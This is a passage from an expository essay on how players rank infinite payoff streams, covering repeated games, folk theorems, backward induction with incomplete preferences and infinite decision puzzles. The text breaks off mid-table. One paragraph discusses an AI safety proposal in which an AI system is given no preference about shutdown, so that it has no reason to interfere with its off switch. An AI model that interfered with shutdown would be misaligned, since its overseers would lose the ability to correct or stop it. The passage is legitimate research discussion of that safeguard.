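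Marinacci therefore requires indifference only to reorderings that keep the long-run frequency of each payoff the same. With further conditions, including a preference for smooth streams, this leads to what he calls the Polya Index. The index averages the payoffs over only the most recent fraction of the stages so far, takes the lower limit of this average as the game goes on, and then lets the fraction shrink to zero. The result equals the long-run average whenever that average exists.

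The index is more pessimistic than the lower limit of the average. In the stream whose blocks double in length, the latest half of the stages are all 0s at the end of each block of 0s, so the index is 0, while the lower limit of the average is 1/3. Marinacci could not find an extra condition that singles out the lower limit of the average, even though it is the most widely used criterion.

He also studies players who don't care what happens in any finite number of stages. A somewhat stronger version of this condition leads to a rule that ranks streams by their lowest average over any long run of consecutive stages. The stream 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, … has a long-run average of 1/2, but it scores 0 under this rule because it contains runs of 0s of every length.

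Nakamura gives a simpler set of conditions for ranking streams by their long-run averages, where those averages exist. He assumes that the player can rank or declare a tie between any two of these streams, and that the ranking meets five conditions:

- It meets uniform Pareto.
- Rearranging finitely many payoffs doesn't matter.
- Adding the same amount to both streams at one stage doesn't change their ranking.
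- Small changes in payoffs don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
- The ranking is consistent with long finite openings. Suppose we replace everything after stage T in each stream with the average of its first T payoffs. If the new version of y is at least as good as that of x for every large enough T, then y is at least as good as x.

The second and third conditions together mean that moving payoff between stages makes no difference. Take two streams that start 5, 1 and 4, 2 and are the same from then on. Adding 3 to both at stage 2 gives 5, 4 and 4, 5, which are rearrangements of each other and so equally good. Removing the 3 from both doesn't change how they compare, so the original streams are also equally good. By repeating such moves, we can spread the first T payoffs of any stream evenly, so only their average matters. The last condition extends this to the whole stream.

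The main disagreement is that Nakamura keeps a complete ranking without sudden jumps but lets a stream tie with one it Pareto-dominates, whereas Jonsson and Voorneveld always respect Pareto dominance but leave some streams unranked. For a player choosing moves in a game, I find such ties harder to accept on a finite graph, where Jonsson and Voorneveld's method can already rank all the streams that stationary strategies produce.

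### When the order of the stages matters

Of the earlier streams 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …, catching up ranks the first higher, because its running total is never behind and is ahead at every odd stage. Swapping stages 1 and 2, stages 3 and 4, and so on, in both streams turns each stream into the other. The ranking therefore reverses, even though the swap only reorders the pairs of payoffs.

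Overtaking doesn't rank the original pair, but it can rank them after a reordering. Asheim and colleagues take the stages in the order 2, 4, 1, 6, 3, 8, 5, …, which gives:

- 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

The second stream's lead now alternates between 1 and 2, so it overtakes the first. A different reordering would favor the first stream instead.

Long-run averages can depend on order too. If we take one odd stage, then two even stages, and repeat, the original streams become 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, …. Their averages change from 1/2 each to 1/3 and 2/3. Reordering both streams in the same way doesn't change dominance, the worst payoff, the lower limit of payoffs or the recurring payoffs.

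Declaring the original two streams, x = 1, 0, 1, 0, … and y = 0, 1, 0, 1, …, equally good causes a different problem. Putting a 0 in front of each turns x into y and y into 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. If a common start doesn't matter, these two new streams must also be equally good. Then x, which is as good as y, must be as good as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, even though x Pareto-dominates it. So a player can't accept the tie, ignore common starts and respect Pareto dominance all at once. The limit of means avoids the contradiction by allowing ties even when one stream Pareto-dominates the other.

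Asheim and colleagues prefer to leave x and y unranked. They look for a rule that ranks one stream above another if, for some finite set of stages, the first stream has the higher total over that set and over every larger finite set containing it. Such a rule ranks 1, 1/2, 1/2, … above 0, 3/4, 5/8, …, because the lead of 1 at stage 1 exceeds the sum of any number of the later losses. It doesn't rank x against y, since we can always add enough odd stages to put x ahead, or enough even stages to put y ahead.

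A ranking that depends on the order of entries in a stream is less troubling in a sequential game, where the stages happen in a definite order, than when the entries stand for people or places with no natural order.

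## How does the ordering change play in a repeated game?

In a repeated game, the players face the same one-stage game again and again, and see all past moves before choosing the next. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. At each stage, Ann and Ben choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives Ann's payoff, then Ben's:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
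| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Ben does, defecting raises Ann's payoff at that stage by 1 and lowers Ben's by 2. If they play only once, both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

Repetition lets the players make threats. Suppose Ben follows the "grim" strategy, cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. If Ann always cooperates, she gets 2, 2, 2, …. If she defects from the start, she gets 3, 1, 1, 1, ….

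| Ordering | Cooperating against defecting | Ann's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict or Pareto dominance | lower at stage 1, higher afterwards | either |
| Lexicographic order | 2 against 3 at stage 1 | defect |
| Discounted sum (normalised) | 2 against 3 − 2d | cooperate if d is at least 1/2 |
| Limit of means | 2 against 1 | cooperate |
| Overtaking | running lead of −1, 0, 1, 2, … | cooperate |
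| Eventual dominance | higher from stage 2 on | cooperate |

At d = 1/2 the discounted sums tie, so Ann has no reason to defect. Waiting to defect doesn't help a discounter, because she faces the same comparison at every later stage.

The grim strategy, used by both players, is a subgame-perfect equilibrium under every ordering in the table except the lexicographic order and discounting with d below 1/2. Permanent defection is an equilibrium under all the orderings, because cooperating with someone who always defects only lowers a player's payoff. So patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Under the lexicographic order, permanent defection is the only equilibrium outcome, because a player who was due to cooperate at some stage could defect and gain 1 there without changing any earlier payoff, and later payoffs can't offset that gain.

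The change under discounting is sudden. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a version of the dilemma in which the only equilibrium for d below 1/2 is to defect at every stage. At exactly 1/2, many other equilibria appear, including the grim one.

### How little strict dominance rules out

Suppose Ann defects and Ben cooperates at stage 1, and from then on Ann cooperates and Ben defects. Ann gets 3, 0, 0, 0, … and Ben gets 0, 3, 3, 3, …. This is a Nash equilibrium under strict dominance. Ann could get at least 1 at every later stage by defecting, but she cannot get more than 3 at stage 1, so no available stream is higher at every stage. For the same reason, any path on which each player gets 3 at least once is an equilibrium path, even if the players don't threaten to punish deviations.

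With threats, still more paths can be equilibria. If both players would defect forever after any departure from the agreed path, that path is a Nash equilibrium under strict dominance unless one player gets 0, 0, 0, … or 2, 0, 0, 0, …. Those are the only streams a player can improve at every stage by always defecting.

Pareto dominance rules out the path that gives Ann 3, 0, 0, 0, …, because 3, 1, 1, 1, … is never lower and is higher from stage 2 on. More generally, if a player cooperates at some stage and the other never cooperates again, the first player could gain 1 immediately and lose nothing later by defecting from that stage on. So each act of cooperation must eventually be followed by one from the other player, and that one by another in return. Either nobody ever cooperates, or both players cooperate infinitely often. Every path of either kind is an equilibrium if both players threaten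 permanent defection, since a player who deviates gives up a later payoff of 2 or 3.

Subgame perfection removes Ann's 3, 0, 0, 0, … in another way. From stage 2 on, the path gives her 0 at every stage, while defecting gives her at least 1, and her earlier 3 no longer counts. But under strict dominance, subgame perfection removes only paths on which some player gets 0 at every stage from some point on. If Ann gets 1 once every million stages and 0 otherwise, the path survives, because permanent defection would give her the same 1 at those stages.

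| Requirement | Paths that some equilibrium produces |
| --- | --- |
| Strict dominance, Nash | all except those giving a player 0, 0, 0, … or 2, 0, 0, 0, … |
| Strict dominance, subgame-perfect | all except those giving a player only 0s from some stage on |
| Pareto dominance, Nash or subgame-perfect | those on which nobody ever cooperates, or both cooperate infinitely often |

Even the Pareto version allows very lopsided outcomes. Suppose Ann always cooperates and Ben cooperates only at stages 1, 10, 100, 1,000, and so on. Ann gets 2 at those stages and 0 otherwise, so her long-run average is 0. She could average at least 1 by always defecting, but she might then miss the next payoff of 2, and under Pareto dominance no number of gains at other stages makes up for that loss.

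Le Roux's procedure for dismissing moves doesn't help either. At every stage, the possible payoffs are {0, 2} for cooperating and {1, 3} for defecting. Neither set beats the other, so the procedure keeps both moves.

### What patient players can sustain

Players who compare averages would not accept an average of 0 here, since each can secure 1 by defecting. This 1 is the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold someone who responds as well as possible. Folk theorems show that almost any feasible payoffs above the minmax can arise in equilibrium, where feasible payoffs are the averages that players can produce by cycling through outcomes of the one-stage game.

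*A Course in Game Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994) proves that, under the limit of means, the Nash equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible payoffs that give every player at least their minmax payoff. The players follow a cycle of actions that gives the chosen payoffs on average. If one player departs from it, the others hold that player to the minmax forever, so any gain from the departure disappears in the long-run average.

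The trouble with such threats is that carrying them out can hurt the punisher. Osborne and Rubinstein give a game with the following payoffs, to which we can attach a story about work:

| | Ben shares | Ben grabs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann works | 2, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Ann strikes | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Ann can threaten to strike forever if Ben grabs, which would limit his payoff to 1. But striking would give her 0 forever, while working would give her at least 1 whatever he does, so Ben has little reason to believe her.

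Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Rubinstein, showed that credible threats can support the same payoffs under the limit of means. Players punish a deviation for a limited time. Suppose Ann strikes for two stages whenever Ben grabs, and then both return to working and sharing. Ben gets 5, 1, 1 instead of 3, 3, 3, so even grabbing repeatedly would lower his average. Striking lowers Ann's total payoff by 4 but doesn't change her average. Sorin (1992) explains in *Repeated Games with Complete Information* that players don't gain by deviating or lose by punishing.

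Under overtaking, the same plan fails. If Ann keeps working through the two stages when she should strike, and Ben shares, her running total stays 4 higher than if she had struck. She therefore prefers not to punish, so Ben can grab without being punished.

To repair the plan, the players must also punish anyone who fails to punish. Suppose that if Ann fails to strike, Ben grabs for the next five stages while she works. Over six stages, striking as planned gives her 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, a total of 8, while refusing at once gives her 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, a total of 7, so she now prefers to strike. Ben gets 5 per stage for carrying out his part, so nobody has to threaten him in turn. In other games the chain of threats can be much longer.

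In *Equilibrium in supergames with the overtaking criterion*, Rubinstein proved the folk theorem for overtaking, for outcomes in which each player makes the same move at every stage and gets strictly more than their minmax payoff. The limit of means also allows payoffs exactly at the minmax, so it supports more equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that a player who compares averages strictly prefers a deviation only if it brings gains at infinitely many stages.

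In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, suppose both players cooperate at odd stages, and at even stages Ben cooperates while Ann defects. Ben gets 2, 0, 2, 0, …, with an average of 1. If he defects from the start and Ann then defects forever, he gets 3, 1, 1, 1, …, also with an average of 1, so he has no reason to defect if he compares averages. But defecting would put his running total ahead by 1, 2, 1, 2, …, so he defects under the overtaking criterion.

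The two orderings also differ when groups of players can deviate together. *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames* (Rubinstein, 1980) studies equilibria that no group wants to leave. Requiring threats to be credible doesn't change which payoffs such equilibria can produce under the limit of means, but it can under overtaking.

### Why discounting needs other punishments

A longer punishment is always more severe under overtaking, but discounting limits how severe any punishment can be. Fudenberg and Maskin use this game to show the problem:

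| | Ben is mild | Ben is harsh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann is mild | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Ann is harsh | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each player's minmax is 0. The folk theorem should therefore cover an average of 0.1 each, which the players get if both are mild at 55 percent of stages and both are harsh at the rest. (This is an odd thing to aim for when both could get 1, but the theorem applies to every payoff above the floor.)

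At a stage where both should be harsh, Ann gains 1 by being mild. To cancel this gain, Ben must hold her to 0 for about 10 stages. He loses 2 at each of those stages by being harsh to her, so he will do it only if he would be punished for about 220 stages for refusing. Ann, in turn, would carry out that punishment only if she would be punished for about 4,600 stages for refusing, and so on.

Under overtaking, the punishments can keep growing. With d = 0.99, by contrast, even holding a player to 0 forever takes away only about 10 in discounted payoffs. Carrying out the first punishment lowers Ben's payoff by about 20, so he won't do it under any threat of this kind. A higher d allows a few more levels of punishment, but at any d below 1 there is a level that no such threat is large enough to enforce.

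Fudenberg and Maskin solve this for two players by punishing both at once. If either player departs from the original path, both are harsh for a fixed number of stages and then return to it. If either departs during the punishment, it restarts. A player who is mild during the punishment therefore gets 0 instead of −1 at that stage but delays the return to better payoffs. With d = 0.99, one stage of punishment is enough in this game if a public random draw selects the moves on the original path.

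By their theorem, any feasible payoffs strictly above both players' minmax levels can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if d is close enough to 1. How close d must be depends on the game and the payoffs. For the prisoner's dilemma, James Friedman's earlier and simpler result is enough. It covers payoffs that are better for everyone than an equilibrium of the one-stage game. Players punish a deviation by playing that equilibrium forever, as in the grim strategy.

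With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition. Suppose three players each choose left or right, and each gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them an average below 1/4, however patient they are. Even if they randomise, at least one of them can always get an expected payoff of 1/4 or more at the current stage by changing their choice. If w is the lowest average that any equilibrium gives, then

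w ≥ (1 − d)/4 + d·w,

and so w is at least 1/4. The players can't punish one of their number more severely because they all receive the same payoff, so a reward for the punishers would also reward the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin's condition excludes such games by requiring the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. The players can then give each punisher a small bonus afterwards without giving one to the offender.

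When players are patient enough, requiring their threats to be credible often doesn't rule out any equilibrium payoffs. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990) gives conditions under which Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria produce the same payoffs for every discount factor d above some threshold below 1.

A folk theorem for discounting may prescribe different strategies for different values of d, which is a problem if the players don't know d exactly. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) follows the idea of Blackwell optimality and studies strategies that remain an equilibrium for every d close enough to 1. The grim strategy is one example, since it is an equilibrium for every d from 1/2 up. When players see all past moves, these equilibria support a large set of payoffs, but a smaller one than the usual folk theorem does. The main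 difficulty is with random moves, because a player is willing to randomise only when indifferent between the moves, and future rewards that make the player indifferent at one discount factor usually don't at another.

### A last stage that is very far away

All these threats require that there is always a next stage. If the players know which stage is the last, both defect there, so neither has anything to lose by defecting at the stage before, and so on back to the start. In the prisoner's dilemma, this holds even without subgame perfection. Sorin shows that every Nash equilibrium of the finite version gives each player an average payoff of exactly 1, however many stages there are.

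Osborne and Rubinstein disagree in their book about whether the contrast between finite and endless games is a defect of the theory. Rubinstein likes the contrast because a known end does affect behavior, as in the last months of a presidency. Osborne replies that if people act as if a distant end did not exist, a model with a distant end should predict that behavior.

A little doubt about the other player can restore cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that in a long enough finite game between two players, a tiny probability that each is "crazy" can support average payoffs close to any pair above the minmax. But which payoffs result depends on the kind of craziness assumed, so the result doesn't narrow down the predictions.

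Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, instead change the number system. They use a version of set theory in which some whole numbers are too huge to count as finite, and players cannot tell certain huge quantities apart. Their prisoner's dilemma has a last stage, a huge number of stages away. Players cooperate by staying silent. If both stay silent, each gets 3. If both confess, each gets 1. If only one confesses, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0.

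If players add up their payoffs, staying silent throughout can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Confessing to a silent partner would bring more each round, but both totals are infinite, so the players treat them as equal. The equilibrium disappears if we subtract 4 from every payoff, because permanent silence then totals minus infinity while confessing to a silent partner totals 0. As with Gale's cake, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point.

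The other orderings give different results over this huge horizon:

- With discounting, the players repeat the one-stage equilibrium in the near future. Any moves at all are possible in the very distant future, since those payoffs have no perceptible weight.
- With overtaking, if the one-stage game has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, repeating it is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the long game, under a mild consistency condition. This rules out cooperation.
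- With the limit of means, repeating a one-stage Nash equilibrium is subgame-perfect. The players can also depart from an equilibrium at finitely many distinguishable moments without affecting their averages.

Under overtaking, the result is the opposite of that for the endless game, where the grim strategy supports cooperation. Every gain of 1 counts under overtaking, so a last stage, however distant, is enough to start backward induction.

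### One changed payoff

The same conflict between orderings can arise without punishment. In Ann's earlier game with Bob, going to his node gave her 2, 2, 2, … and staying gave her 1, 1, 1, …, so every ordering favored going.

Now suppose the move to Bob's node gives Ann 0. Bob's payoffs haven't changed, so he still dismisses right. Ann gets the earlier test stream C (0, 2, 2, 2, …) if she goes and A (1, 1, 1, …) if she stays. Both her moves therefore survive dominance, and under the lexicographic order she stays. She goes under the limit of means, overtaking and eventual dominance, and under discounting if d is above 1/2.

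These answers match the ones for a grim opponent because going, like cooperating, lowers Ann's payoff by 1 at the first stage and raises it by 1 at every later stage. Any ordering that depends only on the differences between payoffs at each stage must give the same answer in both cases. The worst-payoff rule depends on the payoffs themselves. It ranks cooperating higher against a grim opponent, since the lowest payoff is then 2 rather than 1, but here it ranks staying higher.

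Ann should go under both the long-run average and overtaking criteria, but a finite delay matters only under overtaking. She could stay for a million stages first without changing her long-run average. Under overtaking, she should go at once, because each stage of delay permanently lowers her running total by 1.

If the journey to Bob's node took longer, only a discounter's choice could change. A discounter would go only if d were above about 0.933 with ten stages of 0 before the 2s begin, or above about 0.993 with a hundred.

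## Does dismissing options node by node lead to good play?

A player can choose an undominated move at every node and still get a stream that is worse at every stage than another available stream. Suppose Ann moves at two consecutive nodes. At the first, she can take the stream 2, 2, 2, … or pass. Passing gives her a payoff of 1 and leads to the second node, where she chooses between the test streams B (3, 0, 3, 0, …) and A (1, 1, 1, …).

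| Plan | Stream from the first node | Compared with keeping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, … | – |
| Pass, then take B | 1, 3, 0, 3, 0, … | incomparable |
| Pass, then take A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, … | lower at every stage |

Ann can't dismiss passing, because she might go on to take B. At the second node she can't dismiss A, because B gives less than A at every other stage. But if she passes and then takes A, she gets 1 at every stage when she could have had 2. Le Roux's dismissal procedure doesn't prevent this, since it keeps all four moves.

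When Ann reaches the second node, the stream that beats A is no longer available. She passed to get B, but her ranking does not require her to choose it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this kind of choice naive. The player starts a plan that looks good now without considering whether she will stick to it.

A discounter never makes this mistake because she always prefers B to A. She would keep at the first node because the running total 2, 4, 6, 8, … is never below 1, 4, 4, 7, ….

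Foresight also helps. If Ann expects to take A at the second node, she can see that passing would give her 1s instead of 2s, so she keeps. This is backward induction, which works here but fails in a very similar game.

### Backward induction with unranked streams

Suppose Ann can stop and get 1, 1, 1, … or go on. Going on pays her 2 and leads to a choice between 2, 2, 2, … and 0, 3, 0, 3, …. She can't rank those two streams, so she may plan to take the second. Going on would then give her 2, 0, 3, 0, 3, …, which she can't rank against 1, 1, 1, …, so she may stop. Each choice is undominated given what she would do later, but the plan is not a Nash equilibrium because changing both choices would give her 2 at every stage instead of 1.

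Le Roux found this pattern in a one-player game with three outcomes, where the player can rank only two of the outcomes. Thomas Krieger had noticed in 2003 that backward induction can fail in games with vector payoffs.

This can't happen with single numbers, because "at least as good as" is transitive. Payoff streams can also be incomparable, and incomparability isn't transitive. For example, (1, 1, 1, …) is unranked against (2, 0, 3, 0, …), which is unranked against (2, 2, 2, …), yet (1, 1, 1, …) is worse than (2, 2, 2, …).

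Le Roux's repair allows a strategy to permit left, right or both at a node with two moves. Working back from the end, the owner of each node compares the sets of outcomes that the two moves could lead to. One set is better if each of its members is at least as good as every member of the other, and at least one is strictly better than some member of the other. The owner chooses the move with the better set, or permits both moves if neither set is better. {3, 4} beats {3} by this test, but not by the strict comparison in Le Roux's later procedure. Le Roux gives a computer-checked proof that the result is always an equilibrium, meaning that no player can switch to a better set.

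In Ann's game, this method permits both moves at both nodes, so she could still stop and get 1, 1, 1, …. The result counts as an equilibrium because the set of all three streams includes one that she can't rank against 2, 2, 2, …, so even the set containing only 2, 2, 2, … is not better than the set of all three. The method therefore guarantees an equilibrium but still allows Ann to make the mistake of stopping.

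Combining the sets more cleverly would not fully solve the problem, even for ordinary numerical payoffs. Bolt and colleagues prove that no set-valued backward induction of the general kind they study always finds exactly the plays of subgame-perfect equilibria.

### Passing back plans instead of moves

Backward induction is a case of dynamic programming, which relies on the principle of optimality: the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from any node the plan reaches. Mordechai Henig studied this principle in 1985 for returns that are only partially ordered.

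If the principle is restated for undominated plans instead of optimal ones, it holds for Pareto dominance, because adding the same opening to two plans doesn't change their Pareto ranking. If the rest of Ann's plan were dominated, her whole plan would be too. The principle fails for strict dominance, which requires a better payoff at every stage. A plan can be undominated from the start because it ties with an alternative at stage 1, even if its continuation is worse than the alternative's at every stage.

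The converse fails for both kinds of dominance. Passing is the first move of an undominated plan, and A is undominated at the second node, but passing and then taking A is dominated.

Ann can avoid this by working backward with whole streams. At the last node, she lists the undominated streams. Moving back a node, she puts the payoff for the move in front of each stream, adds the streams available from her other moves, and again removes any that are dominated. In the keep-or-pass game, her list at the second node contains A and B. At the first node, it contains (1, 1, 1, 1, …), (1, 3, 0, 3, …), and (2, 2, 2, 2, …), and she removes the first. In the stop-or-go-on game, she removes (1, 1, 1, …) in the same way.

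A list of streams, unlike a list of permitted moves, shows that passing is acceptable only if she takes B afterwards, but it may become very long. Ten two-way choices in a row can produce 1,024 streams, none of which dominates another. An endless game may also have no last node to work backwards from, so finding paths that are undominated from every node they visit requires other methods.

### Checking one deviation at a time

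Game theorists often test a plan for an endless game by asking, at each node, whether the player would gain by making a different move once and then returning to the plan. With discounting and bounded payoffs, if no single change helps, no larger change helps either. But when payoff streams are compared by pointwise dominance, a plan can pass this test at every node and still be bad.

Suppose Ann moves between two nodes, a and b:

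| Move | Payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Stay in a | 0 |
| Go from a to b | 1 |
| Stay in b | 1 |
| Return from b to a | −1 |

The plan "stay in a, return from b" gives her 0, 0, 0, … from a and −1, 0, 0, 0, … from b. A single deviation at either node gives her 1, −1, 0, 0, …, which is higher than the plan's stream at stage 1 and lower at stage 2. So the plan passes every test under strict or Pareto dominance. But going to b and staying there would give her 1, 1, 1, …, which is higher at every stage than the plan's stream from either node.

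Only a deviation that never ends improves on the plan, so testing any finite number of deviations together won't find an improvement. If Ann eventually goes back to the plan, she must return from b at some point after stage 1, and the −1 she gets then is less than the 0 she would have had.

Here is how several orderings compare the single deviation with the plan:

| Ordering | From a | From b |
| --- | --- | --- |
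| Strict or Pareto dominance | unranked | unranked |
| Discounted sum | deviation better by 1 − d | deviation better by 2 − d |
| Lexicographic order | deviation better | deviation better |
| Overtaking | tie | deviation better |
| Limit of means | tie | tie |

Discounting detects the mistake at both nodes, but the limit of means detects it at neither, even though it gives each of these streams a definite value and ranks 1, 1, 1, … highest. So the problem does not come only from the gaps in dominance.

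### Continuity at infinity

The test works for discounting because distant stages hardly matter. Payoffs are continuous at infinity if the most that play after stage T can change a player's overall payoff falls to zero as T grows. With payoffs between −1 and 1, play after stage T can change the normalised discounted sum by at most 2dᵀ, which is about 0.01 for d = 0.9 and T = 50. The limit of means is not continuous at infinity, since it depends entirely on the distant stages.

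To see why continuity helps, suppose d = 0.9 and some endless deviation raises Ann's normalised sum by 0.5. The stages after the 14th can change the sum by less than 0.5, so she would still gain if she deviated for 14 stages and then returned to the plan. From the last stage at which she departs from the plan, she makes only a single deviation. If single deviations never help, she can undo that one without losing anything, then the one before it, and so on until she is back to the original plan. That would mean the 14 stages of deviation gained her nothing, which is a contradiction. So if any deviation helps, some single deviation must help.

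Both steps of this argument fail under dominance. If we cut off the stream 1, 1, 1, … by returning to the plan, it ends in 1, −1, 0, 0, … and no longer dominates 0, 0, 0, …. The second step fails because a deviation that doesn't improve on the plan may be unranked against it, so undoing the deviation can lower the payoff in some periods. This second problem can arise in games with just two choices. In the stop-or-go-on game, Ann plans to stop, and to take 0, 3, 0, 3, … if she reaches the second node. No single change improves on this plan, but changing both choices does.

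If payoffs depend continuously on the play, a general form of backward induction also finds a subgame-perfect play even when there are infinitely many rounds, as Bolt and colleagues point out. Textbooks often say that this is impossible.

Abramsky and Winschel (2012), in *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting*, prove a one-deviation principle without assuming continuity. Their game trees can be infinitely deep, but players receive payoffs only when play ends. They consider only strategies that end play from every position. If a deviation also ends play, only finitely many changed moves can affect the result, so the undoing argument works without discounting. They define subgame-perfect equilibrium by checking one move at a time, so the principle follows almost immediately.

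This approach yields every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the dollar auction, in which two bidders take turns raising their bids and the loser must also pay. In each equilibrium, one bidder always gives up and the other always continues.

The restriction to plays that end is essential. In their simplest game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Whoever stops first gets 0, and the other gets 1. Suppose Ann always stops and Ben always continues. Ann gets 0 however many turns she waits before stopping, so no single deviation helps her. If endless play gave her 2, she would do better by never stopping, but checking single deviations would not show this. Games with infinite payoff streams have the same difficulty.

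### Sticking to a plan

One remedy is to choose a whole plan that is undominated from the start and then carry it out. In the keep-or-pass game, Ann would either keep, or pass and then take B. In the game with nodes a and b, she would go to b and stay.

This conflicts with what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only the parts of the game still within reach should affect which moves are rational. In the keep-or-pass game, a player who starts at the second node may take A, but one who got there by passing may not, although both face the same two streams. The principle is convincing when the player prefers one of the remaining options, since missed opportunities are no reason to take the worse one. But Ann has no preference between A and B, so she doesn't give up a preferred option by letting her earlier choice decide.

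Plans can be much harder to keep when every departure looks like an improvement. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. Eve wants above all to stay in the Garden of Eden, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. She must leave the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking any given piece is better than refusing it, whatever she does about the others. Eve could plan to take a million pieces and stop, but after the millionth she would have a good reason to take another.

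Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve needs to be able to bind herself to a plan. If she can't, and her choice about one piece doesn't influence her later choices, she is rationally required to take every piece and so lose her place in the Garden. Ann doesn't need to bind herself, because once she has passed, A is no improvement on B and she has no reason to abandon her plan.

Ann could also treat her current plan as the default and switch only to a plan she strictly prefers. People often treat their possessions this way, which economists call status quo maintenance. Behavioral economists usually explain it by letting preferences change with what people own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this makes it impossible to judge whether a decision makes someone better or worse off. He instead explains the behavior with preferences that are incomplete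 but don't change.

Such a player's choices can appear circular. Ann would keep A if offered B, keep B if offered 2, 2, 2, …, and give up A for 2, 2, 2, …. But she never trades her way around the circle, because she only swaps a stream for a better one. *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler, 2005) treats such intransitive choices as compatible with rationality.

If Ann's first plan is undominated under Pareto dominance, the principle of optimality implies that she will never find a better continuation. Under strict dominance she might find one later, but if she switches only finitely many times, she will still not end up with a stream that is worse at every stage than one she could have had from the start. The rule is less useful if she begins with a bad plan. If her default is "stay in a, return from b" and she considers only one changed move at a time,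 she will never leave it, so she has to compare it with other whole plans.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proposes a related rule, "Dynamic Strong Maximality", which allows an agent to follow through on any plan that was acceptable at the outset. It adapts a rule for single choices from Bradley, who argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) that rational preferences need not rank everything. Petersen wants to stop agents with incomplete preferences from taking a series of actions that foreseeably leaves them worse off. In the keep-or-pass game, his rule forbids taking A after passing, because that plan was never acceptable.

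A critic in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that an agent who picks a plan at the start will then act as if its preferences were complete. The discussion concerns AI safety, where one proposal is to give an AI system no preference about when people shut it down, so that it has no reason to interfere with the off switch. Petersen replies that choosing one of several acceptable options doesn't reveal a preference for it, since the agent might choose another if it faced the same options again. Both points seem right. In a single play of a game, the other players see only the agent's moves, so they can't distinguish it from an agent with complete preferences. They might be able to if they played the game with it many times.

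Another remedy is to fill the gaps before using backward induction. Le Roux does this by extending the player's partial ranking to a complete one that keeps all the original preferences. In the stop-or-go-on game, Ann ranks 2, 2, 2, … above 1, 1, 1, …, so there are three places to put 2, 0, 3, 0, …:

| Complete ranking, best first | What Ann gets |
| --- | --- |
| 2, 0, 3, 0, … then 2, 2, 2, … then 1, 1, 1, … | 2, 0, 3, 0, … |
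| 2, 2, 2, … then 2, 0, 3, 0, … then 1, 1, 1, … | 2, 2, 2, … |
| 2, 2, 2, … then 1, 1, 1, … then 2, 0, 3, 0, … | 2, 2, 2, … |

She never stops with 1, 1, 1, …, whichever ranking she uses. The result is also an equilibrium under her original preferences, since removing rankings only removes reasons to deviate. The choice between the remaining two streams depends on how she fills the gap, and dominance gives her no reason to fill it one way rather than another. She must also use the same completed ranking at every node, because if she re-ranks the same two streams at the second node, she can make the original mistake again. In endless games, even a complete ranking may not make single-deviation tests reliable, as the limit of means shows.

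### When every step is a gain

Arntzenius and colleagues describe a man in Purgatory who can spend one day in Hell in return for two days in Heaven, after which he will go back to Purgatory forever. At the end of that day in Hell, he gets another offer of two more days in Heaven if he first spends one more day in Hell. The offers never stop, and if he accepts them all, he never leaves Hell.

In this example, a day in Heaven scores 1, a day in Purgatory 0 and a day in Hell −1, and refusing an offer ends the series. Accepting n offers gives n days of −1, then 2n days of 1, and then 0s, for a total of n. A player who uses overtaking therefore always prefers accepting n + 1 offers to accepting n. No plan is best, and accepting forever gives −1, −1, −1, …, the worst stream available.

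Dominance favors neither accepting nor refusing any offer, because accepting makes the next day worse but a later day better. A player who treats each unranked offer as acceptable can therefore accept them all, even though refusing the first would have been better every day. A player who discounts future payoffs eventually refuses, because the extra days in Heaven get further away. With d = 0.99, he accepts 20 offers and refuses the next.

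In this example, the bad plan at least looks bad as a stream. Barrett and Arntzenius (1999), in *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, present a case where even that warning is missing. A bank has an infinite stack of dollar bills numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. An agent who starts with no money repeatedly chooses between two options. At the nth choice, the agent can:

- take one bill from the top of the stack;
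- take 2ⁿ⁺¹ bills from the top, then hand back the lowest-numbered bill in hand, which the bank destroys.

| Choice | Total if always taking one | Bills received if always taking many | Bill destroyed | Total if always taking many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1 | 4 | no. 1 | 3 |
| 2nd | 2 | 8 | no. 2 | 10 |
| 3rd | 3 | 16 | no. 3 | 25 |
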